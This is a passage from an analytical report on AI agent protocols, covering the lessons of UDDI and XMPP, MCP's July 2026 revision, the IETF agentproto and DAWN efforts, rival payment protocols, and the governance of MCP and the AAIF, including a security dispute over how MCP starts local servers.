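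IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran linked copies of a public directory for five years and stopped on 12 January 2006. In a joint explanation preserved in OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, they said the directory's primary goal had been to prove that the specifications worked. It had succeeded by that measure, with more than 50,000 entries. Tilkov (2005), in *UDDI Public Cloud Discontinued*, agreed with another commentator who called this explanation "pure revisionist history". Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort* also mentions long-standing doubts about the project's success. The companies may have described their engineering aims accurately, but they would have had good reason to keep the directory open if many businesses had depended on it.

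Anyone could publish an entry in the public UDDI registry, nobody paid for quality checks, and nobody removed old entries, according to the Microsoft blog post *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005). Once searchers find too many dead entries, they stop searching, and businesses then have little reason to update their listings. Even an accurate entry did not show whether, for example, a hotel would honour a booking. UDDI lasted longer inside companies, where someone was responsible for the contents and users already had reason to trust one another.

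### Google Talk leaves the open network

XMPP, first known as Jabber, is an instant messaging protocol that, like email, lets users of different providers write to each other. The providers' servers connect to each other, an arrangement called federation. The IETF published XMPP as a standard in 2004. Google built its chat service, Google Talk, on XMPP in 2005 and let the service connect to other providers' servers in 2006.

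Other large companies joined only in part. Facebook let people use XMPP programs to log in to its chat service, but its servers did not exchange messages with other providers. In May 2013 Microsoft connected its Outlook.com users to Google Talk without offering the same access in return, and Google's chief executive, Larry Page, publicly complained. The same week Google introduced Hangouts, a replacement for Google Talk that did not federate. Google kept the old service running for a time, but its links to other servers did not support encryption, so when many XMPP operators made encryption compulsory in 2014, they cut themselves off from its remaining users.

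Google could disconnect from other XMPP services without losing much. Suppose that 90 of 100 users are with Google. When Google disconnects, each of its users loses ten possible contacts, while each outsider loses 90 and so has a strong reason to open a Google account. XMPP had other problems, including optional extensions that only some programs supported, so it might have declined anyway. But the protocol still worked after Google left, and people still use it on small open networks.

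### Messaging interoperability by law

The European Union later tried to open messaging by law. Its Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones that ask, without weakening end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable even to the provider. The European Commission designated Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger as covered services in September 2023. They had to support one-to-one messages and files from March 2024. Group chats and calls were to follow in stages.

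The results have been small. WhatsApp entered 2026 connected to only two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, which Meta had announced as its first partners in November 2025. Users in Europe have to opt in. Signal and Threema, two better-known encrypted services, had declined to connect over fears for their users' privacy. The law obliges Meta to answer requests, but rivals are free not to connect. Partners also connect largely on Meta's technical terms, through a protocol Meta derived from XMPP.

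### Which failure threatens agent protocols?

| Way to fail | Clearest case | Early sign in an agent protocol |
|---|---|---|
| The standard arrives before the demand | FIPA's language and the public UDDI directory | Many listings but few completed tasks |
| The standard is too complex to implement alike | WS-* | Compliant products that can't work together |
| The largest user withdraws | XMPP | One company supplies most of the users and keeps its best features private |

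MCP is in demand. Bucknall and colleagues count more than 170,000 supported tools, although UDDI's 50,000 entries show that a long list is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, began supporting MCP across its products in March 2025, which is stronger evidence. Demand for agents that hire unfamiliar agents is less certain. An assistant that discovers a hotel agent and immediately does business with it is close to what FIPA and UDDI promised, and companies may again prefer partners they already know.

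Complexity is a moderate risk that will grow with each optional extension. It could affect safety features first, since a spending limit that only some agents implement has the same problem as a WS-* header that the receiver doesn't support.

Withdrawal by a large company is probably the most serious threat, because a few companies supply the leading models. An open licence lets others keep using a protocol but can't make a large company stay. MCP has some protection that XMPP lacked, because no model supplier makes all the tools its customers need, whereas most of a Google user's friends might also use Google. A2A is more exposed, since a large platform could decide that its customers' agents mostly need to reach one another. A company could also copy Microsoft's half-measure of 2013 by letting its agents call outside agents while refusing calls from them. Any record or cancellation message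 that depended on the shared protocol would then fail to cross the platform's boundary.

### Do language models remove the need for agreed vocabularies?

Language models remove much of the need for agents to share a vocabulary. A FIPA agent that lacked the Hotel vocabulary could do nothing with "book-room", whereas an agent built on a language model can read a tool's plain description and work out that "reserve_accommodation" does the same job. Developers no longer have to agree on terms for every industry before their agents can exchange a first message, which is a large part of why MCP could spread so much faster than FIPA's language.

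But a language model can guess wrongly without anyone noticing. A FIPA agent that received an unknown term was supposed to reply "not-understood". A language model may take "double room" to mean one large bed when the hotel means two small ones, or read €420 as the full price when the city tax is extra. The booking still goes through, and the traveller discovers the mistake at the front desk.

Software that enforces rules still needs fixed terms for amounts, currency, tax, expiry times, refund conditions and the scope of a permission. In his contribution to the 2011 paper, Singh recommends giving up on one general language for agents and letting each community define the terms it depends on. This looks more practical now than it did then, because with language models, travel companies could agree on a dozen fields for money and permission and describe the room in ordinary language.

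## Are agent protocols converging or splitting?

Agent protocols are converging on MCP for tools and, more tentatively, on A2A for delegation. Payment and identity each have several competing proposals, and work on a common way to find agents has only just begun. A hotel company could therefore connect its tools the same way everyone else does and still have to support three payment protocols.

### From rival launches to one foundation

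Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI began supporting it in March 2025. In early 2025, IBM released the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and Google released A2A, both for agents that delegate work to one another. The rivalry between ACP and A2A ended within months. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) records that ACP merged into A2A in August 2025. By then Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation, with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Salesforce among the founding organisations.

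The Linux Foundation launched the AAIF in December 2025 as a home for MCP and related projects. A2A released its first stable version in March 2026 and moved into the AAIF on 17 August.

ACP's merger removed a competitor, while A2A's move to the AAIF only put two protocols with different jobs under the same host, without combining them. The AAIF, which also hosts a traffic-management program called agentgateway, presents its projects as layers of one system. Its director, Mazin Gilbert, told Axios that companies "want the whole stack to be open" (*Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*). A common host should make it easier to settle which protocol does what, though OSI's parties quarrelled even with ISO hosting them all.

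Lists of agent protocols tend to overstate the fragmentation. *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* (Wood, 2026) describes a "rush of competing, overlapping protocols" and still includes ACP, eleven months after ACP merged into A2A. The abbreviation adds to the confusion because it also stands for two protocols that don't compete with A2A: the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles purchases.

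### What the adoption figures measure

Most of the published figures come from organisations that promote the protocols. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports the number of downloads and the size of Claude's directory. The AAIF counts A2A's backers and its own members, and Bucknall and colleagues counted the tools.

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly downloads of MCP's development kits | 400 million, four times as many as at the start of 2026 | How many people or agents use the result |
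| MCP servers in Claude's directory | Over 950 | Servers listed elsewhere, and how busy each one is |
| Tools available through MCP | Over 170,000 | Whether anyone calls them |
| Organisations backing A2A | Over 150 | Whether they run it |
| Members of the AAIF | Over 250, up from fewer than 40 | Which of the foundation's projects they joined for |

Downloads are the most impressive figure but the hardest to interpret, because many companies test their software automatically after every change, and each test may download the kit again. A team that runs 40 such tests a day on a single product can account for 880 downloads in a month of 22 working days. The fourfold growth is more informative than the total if testing habits haven't changed much, but it could also come from coding agents running more tests than people did.

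There are no comparable usage figures for A2A, only named examples. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to hand work to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other Android phone makers, so users can ask them to send a message or start a video call. The main cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon also support A2A. This adoption goes far beyond anything FIPA achieved, but it mostly shows that large companies have built the connections, not how much people use them.

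A better measure would be the number of tasks agents complete for other companies' agents. Nobody publishes this count, so the main evidence for A2A's lead in delegation is that it has no strong rival.

### What changed in MCP in July 2026

The MCP version of 28 July 2026 was the fifth in twenty months and the largest revision since the launch. Before it, an agent had to open a session with a server before it could call a tool. The change looks like this in simplified form:

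```
Before:  initialize                            -> session 1868
         charge_card, session 1868             -> result

After:   charge_card, version, client details  -> result
```

Suppose the payment company runs three servers. Under the old method, the server that opened session 1868 held its details, so the company had to send every later call in that session to the same server or maintain a shared store of sessions. Each call is now self-contained, so any of the three servers can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which makes a busy service cheaper to run.

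Some jobs still take several calls. For example, a hotel's server can now reserve a room and return an identifier, such as hold-77, which the AI model includes when it pays. MCP's maintainers say this often works better than a session, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. But the model can also mix up two identifiers, so the server should check that the caller owns hold-77 before taking payment.

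Servers can still ask the user a question during a call. The server returns the question and a note of where it stopped, and the agent's software resends the original call with the answer and the note. A server may ask only while it is handling a request, so it cannot send the user unsolicited questions.

The revision also set up a formal process for extensions, which are optional features with their own version numbers. Two became official: MCP Apps, which lets a server show an interactive page inside a conversation, and Tasks, which handles long-running work. The maintainers marked three older features as obsolete, including one that lets a server borrow the user's AI model, but all three will keep working for at least a year.

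Other changes broke existing software immediately. An old client that opens with "initialize" can't connect to a server that supports only the new version. Developers who had built on an experimental form of Tasks had to rewrite their code, and the numeric code for one common error changed. The maintainers published the near-final text ten weeks early so that the teams behind the main development kits could prepare. They wrote that they don't intend breaking changes "to be the norm".

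TCP/IP's history suggested that the maintainers of a successful protocol would find a change like this hard to make. MCP's maintainers managed to publish one, helped by official kits that let many developers get most of the new behaviour by updating a library. But getting a new version adopted is harder than publishing it, as the slow spread of IPv6 showed. A better test for MCP will be how many servers still support only the old version in the summer of 2027.

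### Could MCP split from within?

New versions of MCP are a smaller danger than optional extensions, because server operators can support the old and new versions side by side until the suppliers of the leading AI models drop the old one. Extensions could divide MCP's users for longer, because nobody ever has to adopt them. Suppose 70% of agents and 70% of servers support a given extension, independently of each other. A random agent and server can then use it together 49% of the time. If a job needs three such extensions, and support for each is independent of the others, the share falls to 0.49^3, or about 12%.

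WS-* faced the same problem, but MCP has two protections that WS-* lacked at first. An agent and a server declare which extensions they support, and when these differ, they usually fall back on the basic protocol instead of failing to connect. A proposed change to the standard now becomes final only after the maintainers have added a matching test to a shared suite, which they also use to grade the official software development kits.

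Falling back to the basic protocol has a drawback when the missing feature is a safeguard. In the new MCP, the command to cancel a long-running job belongs to the Tasks extension. A hotel server without Tasks can still take a booking, so the traveller might not learn that the extension is missing until they try to cancel.

Tasks also makes MCP more like A2A. A server can answer a tool call with a task number, and the agent can then check on the task, update it or cancel it. A2A offers nearly the same sequence, so a hotel company that has already built an MCP server could add Tasks and decide that it doesn't need A2A. MCP's maintainers do not seem to be pursuing this advantage. Lane (2026) reports in *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension* that MCP's Agents working group became an interest group on 16 October. Interest groups normally discuss ideas rather than write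 specifications.

### The IETF session of 23 July 2026

Formal standards bodies have been slower. In November 2025, two engineers, Cullen Jennings and Jonathan Rosenberg, held an informal meeting on agents at an IETF meeting in Montreal. According to IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), 125 people attended in person and about as many online. Their plans then changed considerably. A draft charter that Raggett (2026) circulated in January proposed a protocol for collaboration between agents, with A2A as the expected baseline. By March, *AI Protocols* (Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) had listed four topics, including a session protocol and limited access tokens. The July proposal, called agentproto, kept the session protocol and left access tokens to other groups.

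The IETF considered agentproto in Vienna on 23 July at a "Birds of a Feather" session, an open meeting to test whether a topic deserves a working group. Presenters from Cisco, Huawei, Alibaba, China Mobile and Nokia proposed a layer underneath MCP and A2A that would maintain a long interaction as it moved between text, voice and video, or between several agents. In one of their examples, a business traveller cancels the hotel but keeps the flight. They argued that the web's existing protocols could not carry such a cancellation through several agents.

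At the end the chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) gives the results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
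| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

About three-quarters of those with an opinion wanted a working group with this charter, but a similar share thought the charter's scope was wrong. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the presenters, warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete", so some of those who objected to the scope may have wanted additions, while others wanted cuts. People probably wanted a group and expected to rewrite its task, which is more or less what the chairs proposed to do next.

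The last row deserves more attention than the vote to form a group, because more than three times as many people were willing to write or review drafts as to implement them. OSI also had plenty of people willing to write documents, but the IETF's success came from running code. The count may understate interest in implementation, since the chairs added that question during the session and far fewer people answered it. The vote to form a group also covers a small part of the IETF. About 210 people answered that question, while APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) counts 1,902 participants at the whole meeting, on site and online.

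The objections explain the vote on scope. Richard Barnes thought sessions looked like a problem for applications, not protocols, and asked for an existing example of a session layer. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already handled sessions and context at scale, would rebuild their protocols on a new foundation. Maxwell Gerber pointed out that MCP was about to remove sessions altogether, which it did five days later. The presenters' slides proposed a session protocol, but Suresh Krishnan, one of the presenters, later said the framework was not a new session protocol.

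Ted Hardie, a long-standing IETF participant, suggested the most useful fix, which was for the group to drop the language of sessions and define how context passes from one party to another across organisations. The people behind MCP and A2A could then treat the work as a supplement to their protocols rather than a replacement. Rosenberg liked the idea. Stephen Farrell was more doubtful and wanted the IETF to wait until someone had shown that agents could pass authorisation information safely, and then fill the gaps.

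A show of hands at the IETF isn't binding, and the chairs took the results to a mailing list for confirmation. The effort was still under way in the autumn. Another IETF group's charter, dated 22 October, lists AGENTPROTO among the groups to coordinate with, and the agenda for a November IETF session on auditing agents lists it as related work. Neither document shows that the IETF had approved a charter for AGENTPROTO.

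Meanwhile, companies released software for a similar problem. *Building the Agent Host Protocol for sessions that continue across devices* (Peet and Lourens, 2026) describes an open protocol that the software platform GitHub presented in November. It keeps an agent's session available as the user moves between an editor, a phone and the cloud. According to Agent Client Protocol's *ACP v2 is available in Preview*, the second version of the code editors' protocol adds background work and rules for replaying a session. If the IETF takes two years to agree on a session layer, developers may already have several by then.

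### Finding agents, and the gateway proposal

The IETF has moved further on discovery, or how one agent finds another. Its session on 21 July was at least as contentious as the one on agentproto. Some participants wanted an agent to be able to search the internet for a French-to-English translator. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, replied that discovery at internet scale was "not plausible", and Rosenberg wanted to exclude it as unsolvable. Others argued over whether to use DNS, whether to include tools as well as agents, and whether discovery made sense without a way to judge trust. According to the IETF (2026) notes, the responsible director, Éric Vyncke, feared that the group would try to "boil the ocean" and was unsure whether it would get a charter.

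It got one in October, after its scope narrowed drastically. The approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), or DAWN, covers three situations: a client can look for agents on a local network (such as all the agents in a shop), inside an organisation, or at an organisation it already has a relationship with. The answer will contain only basic public facts, such as what kind of agent it is, where to reach it and which protocol it uses. The charter excludes searching the wider internet, ranking the results, managing agents' identities and deciding whom to trust.

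Those exclusions avoid most of the problems that ruined UDDI, since a hotel chain has good reason to keep a list of its own agents accurate. In the Lisbon trip example, DAWN could help an assistant that already knows the domain aurora.example find the hotel's booking agent, but it would not help the assistant find a hotel to begin with.

A third Vienna session, Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC), explored gateways that forward requests between agents and apply policies. Such gateways could make a split between protocols less disruptive, but they might lose information when translating between them. Wood notes that the session's organisers did not intend it to form a working group.

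### Rival ways to pay

Agents have at least four payment and commerce protocols, and the list looks more chaotic than it is, because they do partly different jobs:

- Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from September 2025, records what the buyer has authorised. PayPal is working with Google to use it alongside A2A.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released in the same month, lets a shopper complete a purchase inside an assistant such as ChatGPT.
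- The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and the shopping platform Shopify introduced in January 2026, covers a purchase from finding the product to support after the sale. It can use AP2 for the authorisation.
- x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in May 2025, suits small automatic payments. A server answers a request with a price, and the agent pays in digital currency and asks again.

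The sharpest rivalry is between the Agentic Commerce Protocol and UCP, since both define how an assistant checks out at an online shop. Each is backed by a company with a very popular assistant. x402 mostly doesn't compete with them. It would suit an agent that buys a weather forecast for one cent, but a traveller who may want a refund on a €420 room will probably prefer to pay by card.

### Chinese companies and the telephone industry

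Agent protocols could plausibly split along national lines. China has its own leading AI models and phone assistants, and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open project that began there, lets agents identify and contact one another without a central platform. In June 2026, Yao and Liu (2026), of China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud respectively, proposed a complete set of protocol layers to the IETF in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*. They argued that existing agent protocols lack the foundations for use across the whole internet.

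For now, Chinese companies appear to be competing to shape shared standards more than they are leaving them. Huawei and Tencent are using A2A, which Google designed, in products for ordinary phone users, and an Alibaba engineer told the Vienna meeting that Alibaba was deploying MCP. Chinese companies have also brought their proposals to the IETF, where engineers from Cisco and Nokia helped present them. A government could still require a domestic protocol, and China's companies might comply quickly.

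The telephone industry is a somewhat different case. Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) includes 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards, among the organisations outside the IETF working on agents, and one of the DMSC talks covered agents in future 6G networks. At the agentproto session, Arnaud Taddei urged the group to draw on work by the International Telecommunication Union. Operators buy equipment to 3GPP's specifications, so a 3GPP protocol could well become standard for agents that manage a mobile network. It is much less likely to reach a hotel's booking agent, because operators no longer have the monopolies they had in the OSI era and have little hold over agents that run in data centres.

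### Shared protocols on closed platforms

A platform can adopt a common protocol and still decide who may use it. Huawei's phones show how this could happen, since Celia is part of the operating system and delegates to agents inside apps. If a phone maker accepted only agents from its own app store, those agents could all use A2A correctly and adoption figures would show convergence, even though an independent hotel agent was shut out.

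Facebook's partial support for XMPP had a similar effect. The risk is greatest with the companies that supply the most popular assistants, because a hotel depends on an assistant's users more than the assistant depends on any one hotel. Competition limits the risk somewhat, since an assistant that can't book a popular hotel is less useful, and businesses that buy agents from several suppliers want them to work together. Rao Surapaneni of Google Cloud told Axios that these customers were the reason for A2A.

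### A forecast for each layer

The table gives the likeliest outcome over the next two or three years, with the best case for a different one.

| Layer | Likeliest outcome | Best case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Most agents use MCP | Capable agents bypass MCP and use companies' ordinary programming interfaces |
| Delegation | A2A leads, but much delegation stays inside platforms | MCP with Tasks proves good enough, and companies stop maintaining two protocols |
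| Discovery | A shared way to look up known agents, and rival services to search for unknown ones | One assistant or app store becomes so large that its directory is the only one that matters |
| Identity | Several systems for some years, most of them based on existing login standards | A few large identity providers agree on one method and require it |
| Payment | Two or more protocols survive | A card network or regulator imposes a single format |

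The forecast is firmest for tool protocols. MCP has free software, a licence that rivals accept and support from competing model suppliers, which is roughly the combination that TCP/IP had and OSI lacked. No other tool protocol is nearly as widely used. But agents may come to need a tool protocol less, because a model that can read a company's technical documentation and write its own request could skip MCP, much as developers skipped SOAP once a simpler method was good enough. Companies would then lose a standard place to describe and restrict what an agent can do, and many will want to keep one.

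Convergence is less certain for delegation, because demand for hiring unfamiliar agents is unproven. A2A benefits from having no strong rival and from the support of companies that compete with one another. A fair early test would be whether Huawei's assistant begins to accept agents from outside its own app platform.

Agent discovery will probably work like the web, where everyone shares DNS but search engines compete. DAWN has chosen the DNS-like part, which engineers know how to solve. That makes it more likely to finish, but it leaves search, the commercially valuable part, to whoever can build the best version.

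Identity is the least settled layer. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a field so crowded that two independent proposals for authorising agents have the same name, AAuth. One has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. The other would extend OAuth, the usual method for giving one service limited access to an account on another. An IETF group on identity for software has a third proposal. Early disorder isn't necessarily a bad sign; as Grace Rachmany observed in Vienna, what people call fragmentation may just be experimentation. The outcome to avoid is a repeat of SPF and Sender ID, two published methods for checking email senders that could give conflicting results for the same message.

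Payment is the layer where a lasting split would do the least damage to trade. Most shops already accept both Visa and Mastercard, because adding a second network costs little compared with the sales they would lose without it. If 60% of a hotel's bookings came through an assistant using one protocol and 40% through an assistant using another, the hotel would support both, and its payment provider would probably do the work. When sellers can easily use two protocols, the larger one gains little from its size, so both can last. Both would still need to express a traveller's €450 limit in a way that the hotel's software understands.

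## Who decides what goes into agent protocols?

Two Anthropic employees have the final say over MCP. The AAIF, which hosts the protocol, handles money, new projects and common practices. Eight companies hold all but one of the seats on its board. This concentration of control helps MCP change quickly, but it leaves users with little recourse when the people in charge refuse a security change, as they did in 2026 over the way MCP starts programs on a user's computer.

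### Who runs MCP

Anyone can contribute to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Maintainers look after particular areas, such as a development kit, and six core maintainers steer the specification. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and can appoint or remove core maintainers, according to MCP's governance page. A lead maintainer holds the role for life, and if one leaves, the other chooses the replacement.

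Delimarsky became a lead maintainer in April 2026. The announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) credits Delimarsky with much of the protocol's work on authorisation and security. It also named Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), as a core maintainer.

These positions belong to individuals, who keep them if they change employer. The founders chose this partly to prevent capture by any single organisation, according to the original governance proposal for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). But Bucknall and colleagues found in October 2026 that each member of MCP's leadership worked for one of the eight companies that lead the AAIF.

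Suppose that a hotel company's developer wants MCP payment requests to carry a spending limit in a fixed field. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, the proposal would go through these steps:

1. The developer takes the idea to the working group that covers payments or authorisation, and the group agrees to sponsor it. A proposal that has no sponsor after 180 days lapses.
2. The developer builds a working prototype. A design document alone isn't enough.
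3. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it or return it with comments. They consider whether it has community support and fits the project's roadmap.
4. The developer writes the specification text and finishes a reference implementation. Somebody writes a test, along with a file that accounts for every "must" and "should" in the proposal.
5. The sponsor confirms that everything is in place and marks the proposal final.

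The second step resembles the IETF's preference for running code. The fourth step is stricter than the requirements of most protocols in this history, because a safety rule needs either a test or a written reason for not having one. An outsider can start the process, but the core maintainers decide whether it finishes.

Changing the governance rules themselves is harder. Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment, which then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's company for such projects. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) argues that this prevents "governance churn" from frequent proposals. It also rejects electing new leaders because elections are slow and could be disruptive during a transition.

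Bucknall and colleagues conclude that only two people can decide to make MCP more accountable. Formally, those two can only propose the change, and others vote on it. But the two also appoint and remove the voters, so the vote is a weak check.

Model Context Protocol's rules for removing a lead maintainer are vague. The project can revoke a role for misconduct or prolonged inactivity, but its rules don't specify who would revoke a lead maintainer's. The core maintainers can also decide that a lead maintainer is unable to continue serving. Neither rule gives the community a way to remove leaders it thinks are making bad decisions.

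### Eight companies and one shared seat

The AAIF's announcement calls it a "neutral, open foundation" (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Three companies donated its first projects: Anthropic gave MCP, the payments company Block gave the agent goose, and OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. The three donors are platinum members, along with AWS, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. The charter caps platinum membership at eight, so nobody else can join at that level. The price list on Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* marks the $350,000 platinum tier "Not Available".

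Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Gold members, who pay at least $200,000 each, share one board seat and have none on the committee. Silver and associate members have no seat on either.

Two other Linux Foundation bodies spread their seats more widely. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a popular toolkit for building AI models. Suppose that each foundation had 8 platinum, 30 gold and 100 silver members, which would make it somewhat smaller than the AAIF is now. The charters that Bucknall and colleagues compared would produce these boards:

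| Board seats for | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gold members | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Silver members | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Technical bodies, project contributors and others | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Platinum share of the board | 89% | 44% | 35% |

Platinum members could outvote everyone else on the AAIF's board, but not on the other two boards. Bucknall and colleagues found two more features that the other two lack, the cap on platinum members and a three-year "startup period" in which any platinum member that donated a project can veto changes to the charter, new policies, additional projects or a higher cap. They say the companies with this veto are Anthropic, Block and OpenAI.

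The board's chair, David Nalley of AWS, sees the arrangement differently. He writes that electing a Shopify engineer to the shared gold seat strengthens a commitment to "inclusive, community-driven governance" (Nalley 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). He also points out that anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings and that members of every tier can join working groups on topics such as security and identity. This access is real, but the working groups send their proposals to bodies on which most working group members have no vote.

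The AAIF's board doesn't write MCP's specification, and MCP's lead maintainers kept their powers after the donation. But some people hold roles in both. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the AAIF's technical committee, and an MCP core maintainer is its co-chair. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is an MCP core maintainer and, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board*, a member of the board.

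### How the IETF chooses its leaders

The IETF has no members and no fees. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and comment on a draft. The group's chairs judge when it has reached rough consensus, sometimes by asking people in the room to hum. A steering group of senior engineers then approves the final text.

The IETF chooses those senior engineers in an unusual way. Each year it draws ten people at random from eligible volunteers, who can qualify by having attended three of the last five meetings. These ten form a nominating committee, which fills the posts on the steering group, the architecture board and the board of the IETF's administrative company. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition against a leader, the IETF draws another committee the same way, which can remove the leader by a three-quarters majority.

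| Project or body | How its leaders get their positions | How others can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Existing lead maintainers appoint them for life | No procedure for disagreements over direction |
| PyTorch | A lead maintainer serves without a fixed term | A super-majority of core maintainers |
| Kubernetes | Active contributors elect seven people for two years | By voting for someone else at the next election |
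| IETF | The randomly drawn committee appoints them, mostly for two years | By petition and a three-quarters vote |

MCP's governance page cites PyTorch as a model for its hierarchy, but MCP did not copy PyTorch's rule for removing the person at the top.

Large companies are powerful at the IETF too. People take part as individuals, but companies can pay some of them to work on it full time, and people from a handful of companies have proposed many of the key protocols. Choosing committee members at random stops any one company from picking its own representative, but it doesn't remove large companies' advantage. If they employ 60% of the eligible volunteers, they will fill about six of the ten places on average.

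Bucknall and colleagues cite research in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32–42% of draft standards between 2010 and 2019. This is weaker evidence of corporate control than it may appear, because the research counts individuals rather than their employers, and a small core does much of the work in most volunteer projects. They also cite complaints that the IETF's confrontational working style drives away non-profit organisations. A volunteer from a consumer group can join an argument about agent payments, but may not have the time or patience to continue it for three years against people who are paid to take part.

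Open participation also can't make anyone use the resulting standard. The IETF's July show of hands in favour of agent work was not binding. Apple imposed a certificate limit that certificate authorities had voted down in the CA/Browser Forum.

### The dispute over starting local servers

An agent can reach an MCP server over a network, or its software can start the server as a program on the same computer. For the second method, the software reads a command from a configuration file. An assistant that needs to check the traveller's free dates might have this entry:

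```
"calendar": { "command": "calendar-server",
              "args": ["--read-only"] }
```

MCP's official development kits run whatever command is in the entry, without checking that it starts an MCP server. Anyone who can change the entry can therefore choose what the computer runs. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, calls this a critical flaw in MCP's design. OX Security had first contacted Anthropic on 7 January, about a month after Anthropic gave MCP to the AAIF.

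OX estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, although it found only about 7,000 servers open to the public internet. It demonstrated the problem on six working platforms. OX wanted the kits to start only programs on an approved list, or only servers that came with a verified manifest, a file describing what the server is and how to start it. It argued that one change to the kits would protect every product that used them.

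Anthropic declined, replying that "this design does represent a secure default", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. Starting a local server means running a program, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* points out that a malicious server already has control once it is run. On this view, the company that makes the calendar assistant must protect its configuration just as it must its other files. The developers of two other agent toolkits, LangChain and FastMCP, gave OX similar answers.

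Some outside security companies gave more arguments for Anthropic's position. ARMO observed that Jupyter, a tool many data scientists use, has started programs from configuration files in much the same way since about 2015. Cantina noted that MCP already required software to show the user the exact command and get approval before installing a local server.

Both sides are right about different kinds of product. On a personal laptop, the owner normally controls the configuration, and an attacker who can edit it has probably broken in already. Trusting the configuration is much less reasonable on a website where strangers can add tools through a form, and the person most at risk may never see an approval screen. Protection also varies when each application has to provide its own. Of the ten affected products on OX's list, three had a patch, one had added a warning, and six were listed only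 as "reported".

According to Bucknall and colleagues, the proposed fix of requiring manifests would have broken the way every existing local server starts. If 10,000 servers needed a manifest and each took two hours to write and test, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year. With 40,000 servers, it would take four times as long. Nobody would write manifests for abandoned servers. A manifest also wouldn't have stopped the unofficial Postmark server, which turned malicious only in a later version.

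The disruption from requiring manifest checks doesn't by itself justify refusing them, since MCP's maintainers made other breaking changes in July 2026, when they removed sessions. They could have offered the checks as an option first, warned developers for a year, and then turned them on by default. This would have protected new products early without immediately breaking old ones. Anthropic's refusal was defensible as an answer to OX's complaint, but less so as a long-term plan for software that people with little technical knowledge will use.

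How the decision was made is harder to defend. OX took its complaint to Anthropic, which responded even though it no longer formally owned the protocol. MCP's security policy later stated the same position. An outsider who still disagreed could have written a proposal, but either lead maintainer could have vetoed it.

### Does concentrated control make MCP safer?

MCP's early work on authorisation shows how quickly a small group can change a specification. In March 2025 its maintainers adopted a method that let an agent's software register itself with a server it had never contacted. Many server developers lacked the expertise to use this method safely. In one study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6% of the tested servers had a flaw in how they implemented it. The maintainers moved the specification to a different method in November 2025, eight months after introducing the first, whereas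 the IETF took about seven years to revise DMARC.

Much of that difference has other causes. MCP had far fewer users to disrupt than email, and its maintainers kept the flawed method as a fallback for older software. Concentrated control let them agree on a better method quickly, but they could not make everyone stop using the old one.

The same control makes it easy to refuse a change. Bucknall and colleagues list ways the leaders could abuse it, though they don't accuse anyone of doing so: steering MCP towards their employers' products, blocking features that would help competitors, or neglecting security work that their employers don't want. They reject the claim that the arrangement is temporary, because apart from the AAIF's startup period, none of the rules has an end date. They also doubt that dissatisfied developers could start a rival version, even though the licence allows it, because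 most of the companies that might back one already support MCP.

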